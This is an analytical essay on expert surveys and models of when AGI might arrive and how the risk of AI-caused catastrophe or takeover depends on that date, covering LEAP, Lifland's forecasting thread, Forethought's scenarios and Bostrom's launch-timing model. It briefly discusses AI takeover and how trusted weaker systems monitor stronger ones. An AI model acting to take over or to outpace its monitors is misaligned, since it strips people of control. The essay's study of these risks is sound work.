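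AI Impacts was still preparing the results of its 2024 survey in October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

### Why the two medians don't multiply

Combining a forecast date with a conditional risk requires the probability of arrival by that date. The 2023 answers give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a median conditional risk of 5%. Their product, 2.5%, isn't the group's total risk for any horizon. It is too broad for 2047, because the 5% includes catastrophes that happen long after HLMI arrives, and it leaves out every arrival after 2047, so it is incomplete for 2100.

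Using the 5% from one of the extinction questions would be worse. Those respondents had already accounted for the chance that powerful AI comes late or never, so multiplying by 50% would count that chance twice. The arrival figure is also the chance that HLMI becomes feasible if nothing disrupts science, while the conditional question applies only if HLMI exists. A forecaster combining the two would need to account for the chance of a disruption and the chance that nobody builds the machines.

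Even with matching definitions, the group's total has to come from each respondent's own pair of answers, as in the earlier example of three forecasters. AI Impacts has both answers for most of the 1,714 people who gave dates for HLMI. But it asked each for only one conditional risk, so the calculation would require assuming that the danger is the same whenever HLMI arrives.

### Whether and when

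The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel two separate questions about AGI, whether it would arrive this century and when. It defined AGI as affordable commercial AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all the non-physical work they do, and would count it as having arrived once most of the panel agreed that it had.

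According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. If we treat these medians as one person's beliefs, the overall chance of AGI is 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% in about 2057, so 2050 is about seven years too early as the date by which AGI is as likely as not.

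### The 59 leaders

In February 2026, attendees at a summit for leaders in existential-risk work estimated both when AGI would arrive and how likely an existential catastrophe was, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, was 2033. Because the risk question wasn't limited to AI, the 25% also covers nuclear war and pandemics, although many respondents' comments were about AI.

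The correlation between a person's AGI year and their risk estimate was −0.25, so people who expected AGI earlier tended to give a higher risk. A straight-line relationship with the date explains only about 6% of the variance in risk (0.25²). Knowing everyone's AGI year would reduce the typical error in guessing their risk from 24.2 percentage points, the standard deviation of the estimates, to about 23.4. If the 59 people were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.48 to 0.01, so the data are just compatible with no correlation.

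The respondents were not a random sample. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular set of views. Another pointed out that people who think AGI is far off are less likely to become leaders in AI safety. Half of the AGI years given fell between 2031 and 2036, a range so narrow that differences in date could explain little of the variation in risk estimates. Selection could also hide a stronger relationship between date and risk. If people join the field because they think AGI is near or the risk is high, those in it who expect AGI late will tend to think the risk is high.

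Selection can greatly affect the level of risk a survey finds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used a slightly changed version of the first AI Impacts extinction question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. Part of the gap could come from the new wording, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers, or the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

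Early dates don't always come with high risk estimates. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a 2026 survey of national security professionals, the median best guess for AGI was 2032, a year earlier than the leaders' median. But only 40% of respondents gave AI at least a 5% chance of killing ten million people or more by 2050. The question's deadline was 50 years earlier than the leaders', which lowers the figure, but it also covered a harm far smaller than extinction, which should raise it.

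The −0.25 is also hard to interpret because the leaders gave a total risk, which depends on when they expect AGI. Suppose two forecasters both think AI carries a 30% risk whenever it arrives. One gives it a 99% chance of arriving by 2100 and the other gives it 80%, so their totals are 29.7% and 24%. The one who expects AI sooner gives the higher total, although they agree on how dangerous it is. This effect is probably small here, because none of the 59 gave an AGI year later than 2045, but a long lag between arrival and catastrophe would make it larger.

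A cleaner comparison uses conditional risk. Across the eleven reviewers of Carlsmith's report in the earlier table, the correlation between the probability that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and the conditional risk is 0.39. Without Soares, who gave high figures for both, it is 0.23. Reviewers who thought powerful AI more likely by 2070 were again somewhat more worried about it, but eleven people are too few to conclude much from.

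### Across people and within one forecast

A correlation between different people's arrival dates and risk estimates doesn't show whether any of them thinks early arrival is more dangerous. In this invented example, three forecasters are certain that transformative AI will arrive by 2100 but disagree about when.

| Forecaster | Chance of arrival before 2040 | Risk if before 2040 | Risk if 2040–2100 | Total risk |
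|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| B | 50% | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| C | 20% | 60% | 40% | 44% |

All three think AI is more dangerous if it arrives early. If they became certain that it would arrive before 2040, their totals would rise to 10%, 30% and 60%. But the people who expect AI later give higher totals, because they also think it more dangerous whenever it comes. Someone who looked only at the first and last columns might therefore wrongly conclude that evidence of faster progress should make people less worried.

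A group could also show a strong negative correlation between AGI year and risk even if each member thought the date made no difference to the danger. The leaders' correlation of −0.25 therefore can't be used to estimate how much a delay would reduce the risk. To estimate that, a survey has to ask the same person for the risk under different dates.

LEAP came close to this in May and June 2026, when it asked panel members about two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance in the slow world, and 10% in the rapid one, that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Because the same panel answered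 for both worlds, the gap can't come from pessimists expecting faster progress. Part of it could still come from the fixed 2100 deadline, since powerful AI that exists by 2030 has more time to cause a catastrophe before then.

To combine the two figures into a total, we would also need the probability of each world and of a third, moderate one. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. A reader objected that this misreports the answers, because the question asked what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030. An expert who expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" would answer 23%, even if they were almost sure that most would choose something else.

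### The general factor of doom

Some people suspect that correlations between worrying answers come from a "general factor of doom", a tendency to be pessimistic on every question. Someone with this tendency might expect that AGI will arrive soon, alignment will be hard, governments will respond badly, and takeoff will be fast, meaning that AI will go quickly from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. These answers would look like four separate reasons for worry but would all come from one disposition.

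The main counterargument is that many of these views ought to go together. Early arrival and a fast takeoff both leave people less time to prepare, so anyone who expects them has reason to estimate a higher risk. A single belief can also lead to several worrying views. Someone who thinks current research leads to AGI by default and with little warning can reasonably expect both a fast takeoff and poor coordination.

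In an online exchange, one participant listed pessimistic views that such a belief doesn't explain, such as the view that warning signs won't change anyone's behaviour at all, and extreme confidence that somebody will pour resources into AGI despite serious efforts to stop it. A belief that it is hard to align anything, including institutions, could explain some of these, but the participant thought the case for strong correlations was weak. The person defending the correlations largely agreed that these views should be only mildly related to timelines and takeoff, and proposed measuring how closely they are related in practice. A correlation much stronger than that would be a sign of bias.

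It is unclear even whether a slower takeoff should go with earlier or later AGI. One argument in the same exchange was that a slower takeoff makes AGI arrive sooner, because AI starts to speed up research earlier. But if AGI is very hard to build, it will probably arrive late and have a slow takeoff.

The leaders' survey gives little support to the idea that a general tendency to expect the worst strongly influences both people's dates and their risk estimates. Most people in that group see early AGI as bad news, so such a tendency should have produced a clear negative correlation between date and risk, but the correlation was weak. It might have been stronger if their dates had varied more. Results from a broader sample would be harder to interpret, because an optimist who welcomes AGI may also expect it soon.

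There is more support for a general tendency to give high estimates of risk. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear threats. As with the answers to Bates's survey, the cause could be temperament or a shared belief that institutions are incompetent. Asking the same people about asteroid impacts or supervolcanoes would help separate the two explanations, because incompetent institutions don't make an eruption more likely.

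## Estimates of risk for each arrival date

In September 2022 Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, knew of no survey that had asked people how the risk from AI would vary with its arrival date. He invited readers of two online forums to estimate, for each of five periods, the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived then, and he posted his own estimates.

### Lifland's table

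Lifland's *Forecasting thread* (2022) also gives his probability that AGI would arrive in each period, so the formula for total risk applies directly. The last two columns below keep his conditional risks but replace his arrival probabilities with invented ones that a forecaster might hold in 2026.

| AGI arrives | Conditional risk | Arrival chance, 2022 | Contribution | Arrival chance, 2026 (invented) | Contribution |
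|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.8% | 25% | 15% |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.4% | 50% | 27.5% |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 15% | 7.5% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.1% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Total | | 100% | 50.45% | 100% | 54.5% |

The new dates raise the chance of AGI before 2040 from 37% to 75% and move the median from about 2050 to about 2035. Yet the total risk rises by only four percentage points.

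Moving probability from one arrival period to another changes the total risk by the amount moved times the difference between the two periods' risks. Neighbouring periods in Lifland's table differ by five percentage points, so moving a further 25 percentage points of probability from the 2030s to the years before 2030 would add 1.25 points to the total. Changing the arrival dates alone could not take the total below 45% or above 65%.

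A median of 2035 is close to Lifland's later view. In the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), he gave 2035 as his median for AI that beats top human experts at nearly every mental task, and thought he might soon move it to 2034. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works, then moved his date for fully automated coding more than a year earlier. In the summer the group moved its dates slightly earlier again. If he still held his 2022 conditional risks, these shifts would not have changed his total risk estimate much.

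The 50.45% estimate has no end date, so it isn't comparable with estimates for 2070 or 2100. It also assumes that AGI will eventually arrive. If ten points of the 38% in the last row were moved to "never", the total would fall by 4.5 points. Lifland's question didn't define AGI, and one reader asked what he meant by it.

Lifland started from an overall risk of about 50% and divided the other 50% into three kinds of success. In 10% of futures, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and the date hardly matters. In 20%, alignment is hard, but researchers solve it without much help from governments. A later date would give their field more time to grow, though it might also leave them less time to work with powerful systems. In the last 20%, governments and companies slow development. He was unsure whether a later date would help there, because the leading developers might by then care less about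 alignment, but he guessed that it would help slightly by allowing more warning signs. He roughly translated these judgments into numbers to get the gentle slope, and he labelled the exercise exploratory.

### Steeper answers

Most of the people who answered him thought the date mattered more. About thirty gave a risk for all five periods, and all but one put it lower after 2060 than before 2025. The exception's estimate fell from 25% to 15% and then rose to 45%. In October 2022 the thread also became a forecasting question, Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on ...* (2022).

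The table below shows some of the answers. The last two columns apply Lifland's 2022 dates and the invented 2026 dates to everyone, so that only the conditional risks differ. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario Lifland helped write. Ryan Greenblatt is an AI safety researcher.

| | Before 2025 | 2025–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2060 | After 2060 | Total, 2022 dates | Total, 2026 dates |
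|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 50.5% | 54.5% |
| Kokotajlo | 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 60.7% | 72.5% |
| Greenblatt | 73% | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% | 34.6% | 41.1% |
| Median of those who answered all five | 85% | 75% | 63% | 46% | 35% | 49.3% | 60.7% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | 50% | 50% | 28% | 16% | 15% | 22.0% | 30.4% |

(The last Metaculus period ends in 2099. The totals in the median row treat the five medians as one person's beliefs.)

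The same change of dates raises the total by more than a third with the Metaculus figures, compared with a twelfth with Lifland's. Moving another 25 percentage points of probability from the 2030s to before 2030 would add 5.5 points to the Metaculus total and 1.25 to Lifland's. The median respondent in the thread had a total close to Lifland's on the 2022 dates, 49.3% against 50.5%, but is six points above him on the updated dates. Two people can therefore agree on the total risk but revise it by very different amounts if they learn that AGI is coming sooner.

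All of these answers are weak evidence. The forum readers chose to take part and could see one another's figures. Metaculus has a forecast for each of five periods, but AGI can first arrive in only one of them, so at most one forecast can ever be checked against what happens, and the question stays open until 2125.

Risk estimates also depend heavily on the kind of catastrophe and the time allowed for it, as another Metaculus question shows. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) asks for the chance of extinction within five years of AGI, whenever AGI comes. The forecast was 2% in late 2025, compared with 28% for existential catastrophe if AGI arrives in the 2030s. If one person held both views and applied the 2% to AGI arriving in the 2030s, extinction within five years would make up at most about a fourteenth of that person's existential risk. The rest would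 have to come later or leave people alive but without control of their future. However, different people probably answered the two questions, so some of the gap may be due to disagreement between them.

*Results Prediction Thread About How Different Factors Affect AI X-Risk* reports a smaller poll from early 2023 that specified the arrival date more precisely. It collected predictions from 26 people on one of the forums Lifland had used. The median estimate of the chance that AGI would cause an extinction-level catastrophe was 50% if it arrived on 1 January 2030 and 41% if it arrived at some point before 2100. The second figure averages over early and late arrivals, so the nine-point difference understates how much the respondents thought the risk would fall between 2030 and the end of the century.

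### Why an early arrival might be more dangerous

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest account of why the risk might depend on the arrival date. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that AI is less likely to take over if it comes later, but doesn't estimate the probability for any of the three dates.

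Part of the case is that safety work accumulates. An arrival in 2035 instead of 2027 allows eight more years of research on alignment, security and the design of institutions, and 2045 allows eighteen. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates it would be two to six times as large after eight years. Growth in people and money doesn't translate directly into safety, since the easiest research comes first and some problems may be impossible to study until more powerful systems exist.

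Institutions would also have more time. In the 2027 scenario, governments have barely adopted AI and no binding international agreement covers it when the transition begins. By 2035, officials and companies would have had a decade of experience with systems at least as good as today's. Governments might use that decade badly, but they would have seen more of the problem.

Early arrival may also bring a faster takeoff. AI can speed up its own improvement by writing better software, designing better chips, or building more chip factories. Software is the quickest of these loops, and Forethought expects the quicker loops to be automated earlier. AI that arrives soon would then improve too fast for anyone to respond. Many plans for controlling a powerful system rely on a slightly weaker system, which people already trust, to monitor it and help train it. If abilities jump too quickly, the trusted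 system falls too far behind to be useful.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) uses many simulations with different assumptions to estimate how takeoff speed relates to arrival date. In 17% of the simulations, takeoff has an especially strong feedback loop, in which each doubling of AI's boost to research takes less than 70% as long as the one before. Among simulations where AI surpasses the best human programmers in 2027, the share is 35%.

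The modellers partly built this link in themselves. They specified that AI which improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at choosing research directions, so the 35% follows from their beliefs and isn't evidence for them. The link would also have a limited effect on risk. Suppose catastrophe has a 60% chance after a fast takeoff and a 40% chance otherwise. The overall risk is then 43.4%, and the risk given arrival in 2027 is 47%. Doubling the chance of a fast takeoff adds less than four points, roughly one step in Lifland's table. For risk to vary steeply with arrival date, there must be a much larger gap in risk between fast and slow takeoffs, or some other reason.

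Ajeya Cotra, whose arrival model Carlsmith used, wrote in an early 2026 essay that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect it to start later. She thinks much of the remaining disagreement about risk is about takeoff. Many unworried people now expect what they call AGI within ten years, but think it will take far longer to change the physical world. Asking them to estimate the risk for each AGI arrival date would miss the date they care about, which is when AI changes the physical world.

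### Why waiting might not help

Today's leading systems learn from huge amounts of human writing before developers train them to behave well. Forethought thinks this may make them unusually safe, because they already understand human values in some depth. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games would have no such background. The sooner superhuman AI arrives, the more likely it is to descend from today's systems, and a long delay gives developers time to switch to a less safe kind of system.

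The 2023 poll roughly tests that idea, because it held the date at 2030 and varied the method. The median estimate of the risk was 60% with today's training methods and no other breakthrough, and 50% with a new kind of machine learning. The means were almost equal, at 52% and 50%, so the respondents as a group didn't regard the current approach as safer. Some may have taken "no other breakthrough" to rule out breakthroughs in safety too, which would have raised their estimates for today's methods.

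Delay also changes who is likely to build the AI. Forethought expects an American company to build it first if it arrives in 2027, but considers China and the United States about equally likely to lead by 2045. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading American companies, which makes those companies more likely to adopt their methods. A government project, or a company in another country, might not listen to them. Some of the safety research done during a delay might therefore go unused, but the change of leader would raise takeover risk only if the new leaders took less care than the current ones.

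Waiting has another drawback if the years before superhuman AI are themselves dangerous. Early AI might help people engineer pandemics, and rivalry over AI might lead to a war between great powers. These are state risks, which build up with the time spent in a situation, whereas a step risk comes from making a transition, however long it takes. A longer wait adds to the state risk even if it makes the step to superhuman AI safer. The effect is small in Forethought's estimates, where the chance of avoiding such disasters over the next century or so is two or three percentage points lower in the 2045 scenario than in the 2027 scenario.

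The years before AGI may also matter less than the months just after it. In *AI 2027*, a company notices signs that its AI is misaligned, and the outcome depends on whether it uses a lead of a few months to switch to a safer design. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write a happy ending for a world where alignment needed a much longer slowdown, but couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic. If the critical safety work requires access to nearly superhuman systems, a ten-year delay in building them might reduce the risk less than an extra year spent studying them.

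### Delay and difficulty

A late arrival can have several causes, and they don't all make AI safer. Intelligence might be hard to build, in which case AI would probably arrive late and improve slowly, giving people time to correct mistakes. But a government could also delay AI that was easy to build, and the AI might then improve as fast as it would have without the delay. A forecaster who gives a lower risk for arrival in 2050 may be thinking mainly of the first case.

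Suppose that AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and that the arrival date itself has no effect on the danger.

| | Chance of AGI by 2035 | Chance of AGI later | Risk whenever it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is easy to build | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| AGI is hard to build | 20% | 80% | 20% |

If AGI arrives by 2035, it was probably easy to build, and the risk is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20%, or 36%. If it arrives later, the risk is 24%. These are correct conditional risks, and a forecaster should become more worried on learning that AGI is close. But a treaty that postponed every arrival until after 2035 would leave the total risk at 30%. Anyone who used the 24% to predict the treaty's effect would wrongly expect a six-point reduction.

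Kokotajlo made a similar distinction when he explained his answers to Lifland. He said that his overall risk estimate would be below 50% if he expected AGI as late as Cotra did in 2022, yet he put the risk at 50% for AGI arriving in 2040–2060. Because he expected AGI much sooner, a late arrival would partly mean that he had been wrong about the difficulty and partly that something strange had happened. His example was an AI accident in 2025 that leads to a ban that holds for 15 years, until North Korea builds AGI anyway. By then computing power would be cheaper, and the takeoff could be faster than it would have been without the ban.

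Kokotajlo raised the same doubt about the AI Futures Project's model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* records his view that a late takeoff might be extremely fast, because a lot of computing power would have accumulated and the first successful methods would use it inefficiently, leaving large gains for the AI to find. Cotra's link between slow takeoff and late arrival could still hold if AI arrives late because it is hard to build, while Kokotajlo's concern applies most if the delay comes from a ban or a missing idea.

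General pessimism, which *Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger, 2022) warns about, could also produce some of the slope. A person's general pessimism is the same for all five of Lifland's periods, so it can't by itself explain why their risk estimate falls from one period to the next. But someone who feels that an early date is bad news may raise their estimate for it without a reason for the size of the increase. Asking separately about takeoff, safety research and competition at each date would show whether people's reasons account for the whole slope.

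To judge a policy of delay, a forecaster would need to estimate the risk with and without the delay, for the same underlying difficulty. Forecasters answering Lifland's question or the Metaculus version instead estimate the risk they would expect on learning when AGI arrived. Those estimates are right for calculating total risk but not for deciding whether to slow down.

### What avoiding a takeover is worth

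The arrival date also matters in ways that estimates of takeover risk leave out, even if those estimates are correct. Humanity could keep control of AI and still have a poor future, for example if a few people seized all the power. Forethought's Mia and Will each estimated how good the future would be for the three dates, assuming that AI doesn't take over. They multiplied four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it.

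| Probability of | Mia: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Will: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
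| Value of the future, as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Extreme concentration means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. Failures of reflection include fixing society's values too early. Failures of bargaining include threats or bad rules that stop people with different values from reaching a good compromise. The last row is a multiplier, where a value of 1 would mean that avoiding an AI takeover guaranteed a nearly ideal future.

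Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14. The correction reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75% but doesn't change her ranking of the three dates. Both authors ranked 2035 first. They worried that a sudden takeoff in 2027 could let a small group seize power. They also worried that China would be more likely to lead if transformative AI arrived in 2045, since they considered extreme concentration of power much more likely under Chinese than American dominance.

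On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions of the four factors add up, the first row accounts for less than a fifth of the improvement between 2027 and 2035 for either author. This is less than one would expect from the explanation for 2027. The rows on values and reflection account for the rest. Power also affects the values row, because both authors thought that a group of, say, 100 rulers would be less likely to include people with good values. But the values and reflection rows also contain the authors' least certain guesses. Will's estimates for good enough values are less than a third of Mia's at every date, and he said he was particularly unsure about reflection.

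Multiplying these values by the chance of avoiding takeover can change which date looks best. Treating Lifland's conditional risks as takeover risks, that chance is 40% for 2027, 45% for 2035 and 50% for 2045. With Mia's corrected values, the products are 0.084, 0.124 and 0.078, so 2045 has the lowest risk and also the lowest expected value. With the steeper Metaculus risks, the products are 0.105, 0.198 and 0.132, and 2045 moves ahead of 2027. The date 2035 comes first either way, and it does with Will's values too. (The combination is rough, because an existential catastrophe caused by AI could include some of the power grabs that Forethought counts separately.)

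The values also affect where a given effort does the most good. Preventing a takeover achieves more if the future without one would be worth 0.27 than if it would be worth 0.21. Work on the 2027 scenario is therefore the better choice only if it reduces takeover risk by at least 1.3 times as many percentage points as work on the 2035 scenario, roughly, using Mia's figures, or nearly 1.6 times as many using Will's. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may achieve that larger reduction, but funders probably won't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so short a time.

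The authors had expected later dates to come out best but changed their minds while making the estimates, mainly because of the growing chance that China leads. They also said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first.

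## Models in which delay changes the risk

Several models estimate how deliberately delaying transformative AI would change the risk of catastrophe, which forecasts of risk by arrival date can't do. These models rely on explicit assumptions about how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous and what else could go wrong during the delay.

### Hazard rates, state risk and step risk

A hazard rate applies to a world that has so far escaped catastrophe. Adding it up over a whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe during that period is

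P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of 11.3%. The probability is below 12% because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if it hasn't already happened. The gap between H and the probability widens as H increases. A 75% risk corresponds to an H of 1.386, and halving the hazard throughout lowers that risk to 50%, rather than halving it to 37.5%.

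Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risk, which builds up over time, from step risk, which comes from a transition. Delay reduces step risk only if people use the time to make the transition safer.

Suppose AI has to pass through ten levels of ability. Each level carries a state hazard of 0.5% a month, and each advance to the next adds a step hazard of 2%. At one month per level, the total hazard H is 0.05 + 0.20, and the risk is 22%. At three months per level, H is 0.15 + 0.20, and the risk rises to 30%. If the extra time lets researchers halve every step hazard, H is 0.15 + 0.10, and the risk is 22%, the same as at one month per level.

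### The best time to launch

The simplest timing model has one state risk and one step risk. Until somebody launches superintelligence, the world faces a background hazard of m a year from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers. A successful launch ends that hazard. A launch at time t fails with probability p, which starts at p₀ and falls at a rate g as safety research advances. Humanity has to survive the wait and then the launch:

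P(survival) = e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−gt))

Waiting another year lowers the launch risk by about g × p. It costs about m × (1 − p), because a background disaster makes a difference only where the launch would have gone well. Waiting is worthwhile while the gain exceeds the cost. The two are equal, and survival is most likely, when the launch risk has fallen to

p = m / (m + g)

If the background hazard is 0.5% a year and the launch risk starts at 30% and falls at 10% a year, the threshold is 0.5/10.5, or about 4.8%. The launch risk reaches it after ln(30/4.76)/0.1 years, or about 18 years.

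| Wait | Launch risk | Background risk during the wait | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 10 years | 11.0% | 4.9% | 15.4% |
| 18.4 years | 4.8% | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| 30 years | 1.5% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| 50 years | 0.2% | 22.1% | 22.3% |

(If the launch risk falls by exactly 10% each year, which is a slightly faster rate, the best wait is 17.9 years and the threshold 4.5%.)

Launching eight years early or twelve years late is only about two percentage points worse than launching at the best time, so the exact date matters much less than avoiding an immediate launch. The risk threshold for launching doesn't depend on the starting risk. A pessimist who starts from 90% should wait 11 years longer than someone who starts from 30%, but both should launch when the risk falls to 4.8%.

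*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) explores this trade-off and also finds a way for safety research to backfire. Suppose a careful developer has privately cut its launch risk from 25% to 15% and is still working towards 4.8%. A rival that would accept a 20% risk is stuck at 25%. If the careful developer publishes its method, the rival launches at once and humanity faces a 15% risk. If it keeps the method secret and finishes the work, the total risk is about 10%, including the background danger during the wait. Binder calls this a risk compensation effect. The effect depends on the rival making no progress of its own; otherwise the rival would soon reach 20% and launch anyway.

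Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) weighs the same dangers and concludes that delay tends to reduce total existential risk when the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks combined, and to increase it when the risk from AI is relatively low. In the simple model, waiting helps only if g is greater than m × (1 − p)/p, which is about 1.2% a year when the launch risk is 30% and the background hazard is 0.5%. If research makes no difference to the launch risk, waiting never raises the chance of survival, however dangerous the AI is.

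An earlier model on the GiveWell blog calculated how much more dangerous AI would have to become by arriving sooner to cancel the benefit of fewer years of exposure to other risks. One set of inputs came from a conference where the median participant estimated a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including five percentage points from AI. If the other 14 points are spread evenly over 2015–2100, ten years account for about 1.6 points. Bringing AI forward by a decade would then increase the total risk of extinction if it raised the risk from AI from 5% to more than about 6.6%.

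Part of the decline in forecast risk with later arrival dates reflects how hard AI is to build, which a deliberate delay wouldn't change, so g can't be taken directly from these forecasts. Lifland's conditional risk fell from 60% for AGI in 2025–2030 to 50% for 2040–2060, or about 0.8% a year. If g equalled that rate and the background hazard were 0.5%, launching would be justified at a risk of 38%. The Metaculus figures fell by about 5% a year over the same periods, which would put the threshold at 9%.

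### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) aims to maximize the life expectancy of people who already exist, rather than humanity's chance of survival. It compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The paper assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone immediately.

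If x is the chance of failure, launching now raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so for any x below 97%. This threshold compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that a 97% risk is worth taking when people could wait for a lower one. The threshold also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, it would be 33%.

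When Bostrom lets people choose the date, his formula is almost the same as the one for survival. The background hazard is now ordinary death, at one in 40 or 2.5% a year. Writing m₀ for that hazard, m₁ for the hazard after a successful launch and r for the rate at which the launch risk falls, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The table gives his waiting times for some of the cases he considers. The second column applies the formula.

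| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.4% | None | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

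(The paper prints 14.3 years for a 95% starting risk and 1% progress, but its formula gives 31.4.)

The waits are short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon finished. They are also short when it is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk only slightly while people keep dying. Long waits make sense only when research moves at a moderate speed and the starting risk is high.

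The best time to launch depends heavily on the goal. If the launch risk starts at 30% and falls by 10% a year, and the background hazard is 0.5% a year, someone maximising humanity's chance of survival would wait 17.9 years. Bostrom's formula, which maximises the life expectancy of people alive now, gives a wait of 4.5 years, when the launch risk is 18.6%. Launching that early raises the total risk of extinction from 12.7% to 20.4%. Waiting 17.9 years would reduce the life expectancy of people alive now from about 1,020 years to about 870, because more of them would die before the launch.

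Bostrom finds that his main result still holds after several changes to the model, which is true if safety research is fairly quick but not if it is slow. The rows below show how the recommended wait changes for a starting risk of 50% as each assumption is added to those above it.

| Assumption | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | None |
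| Each later year counts 3% less | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | None |
| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

In the second column, a standard discount rate changes the result from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait, and doubling the quality of later life changes it back to an immediate launch.

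### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. In his scenarios, the risk of catastrophe from launching AGI falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that.

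In one scenario, AGI is five years away, a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and that risk falls by 5% a year until AGI exists. The best plan in the model is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists. If people could also speed up its development, the best plan would be to have AGI immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. The risk at launch would then be about 26% instead of 20%, because the world would have skipped five years of earlier research. Bostrom sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It assumes that safety research will speed up greatly once AGI exists, which nobody can check yet.

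He also models tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail than a safe one. The best plan is then for developers to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. The plan helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

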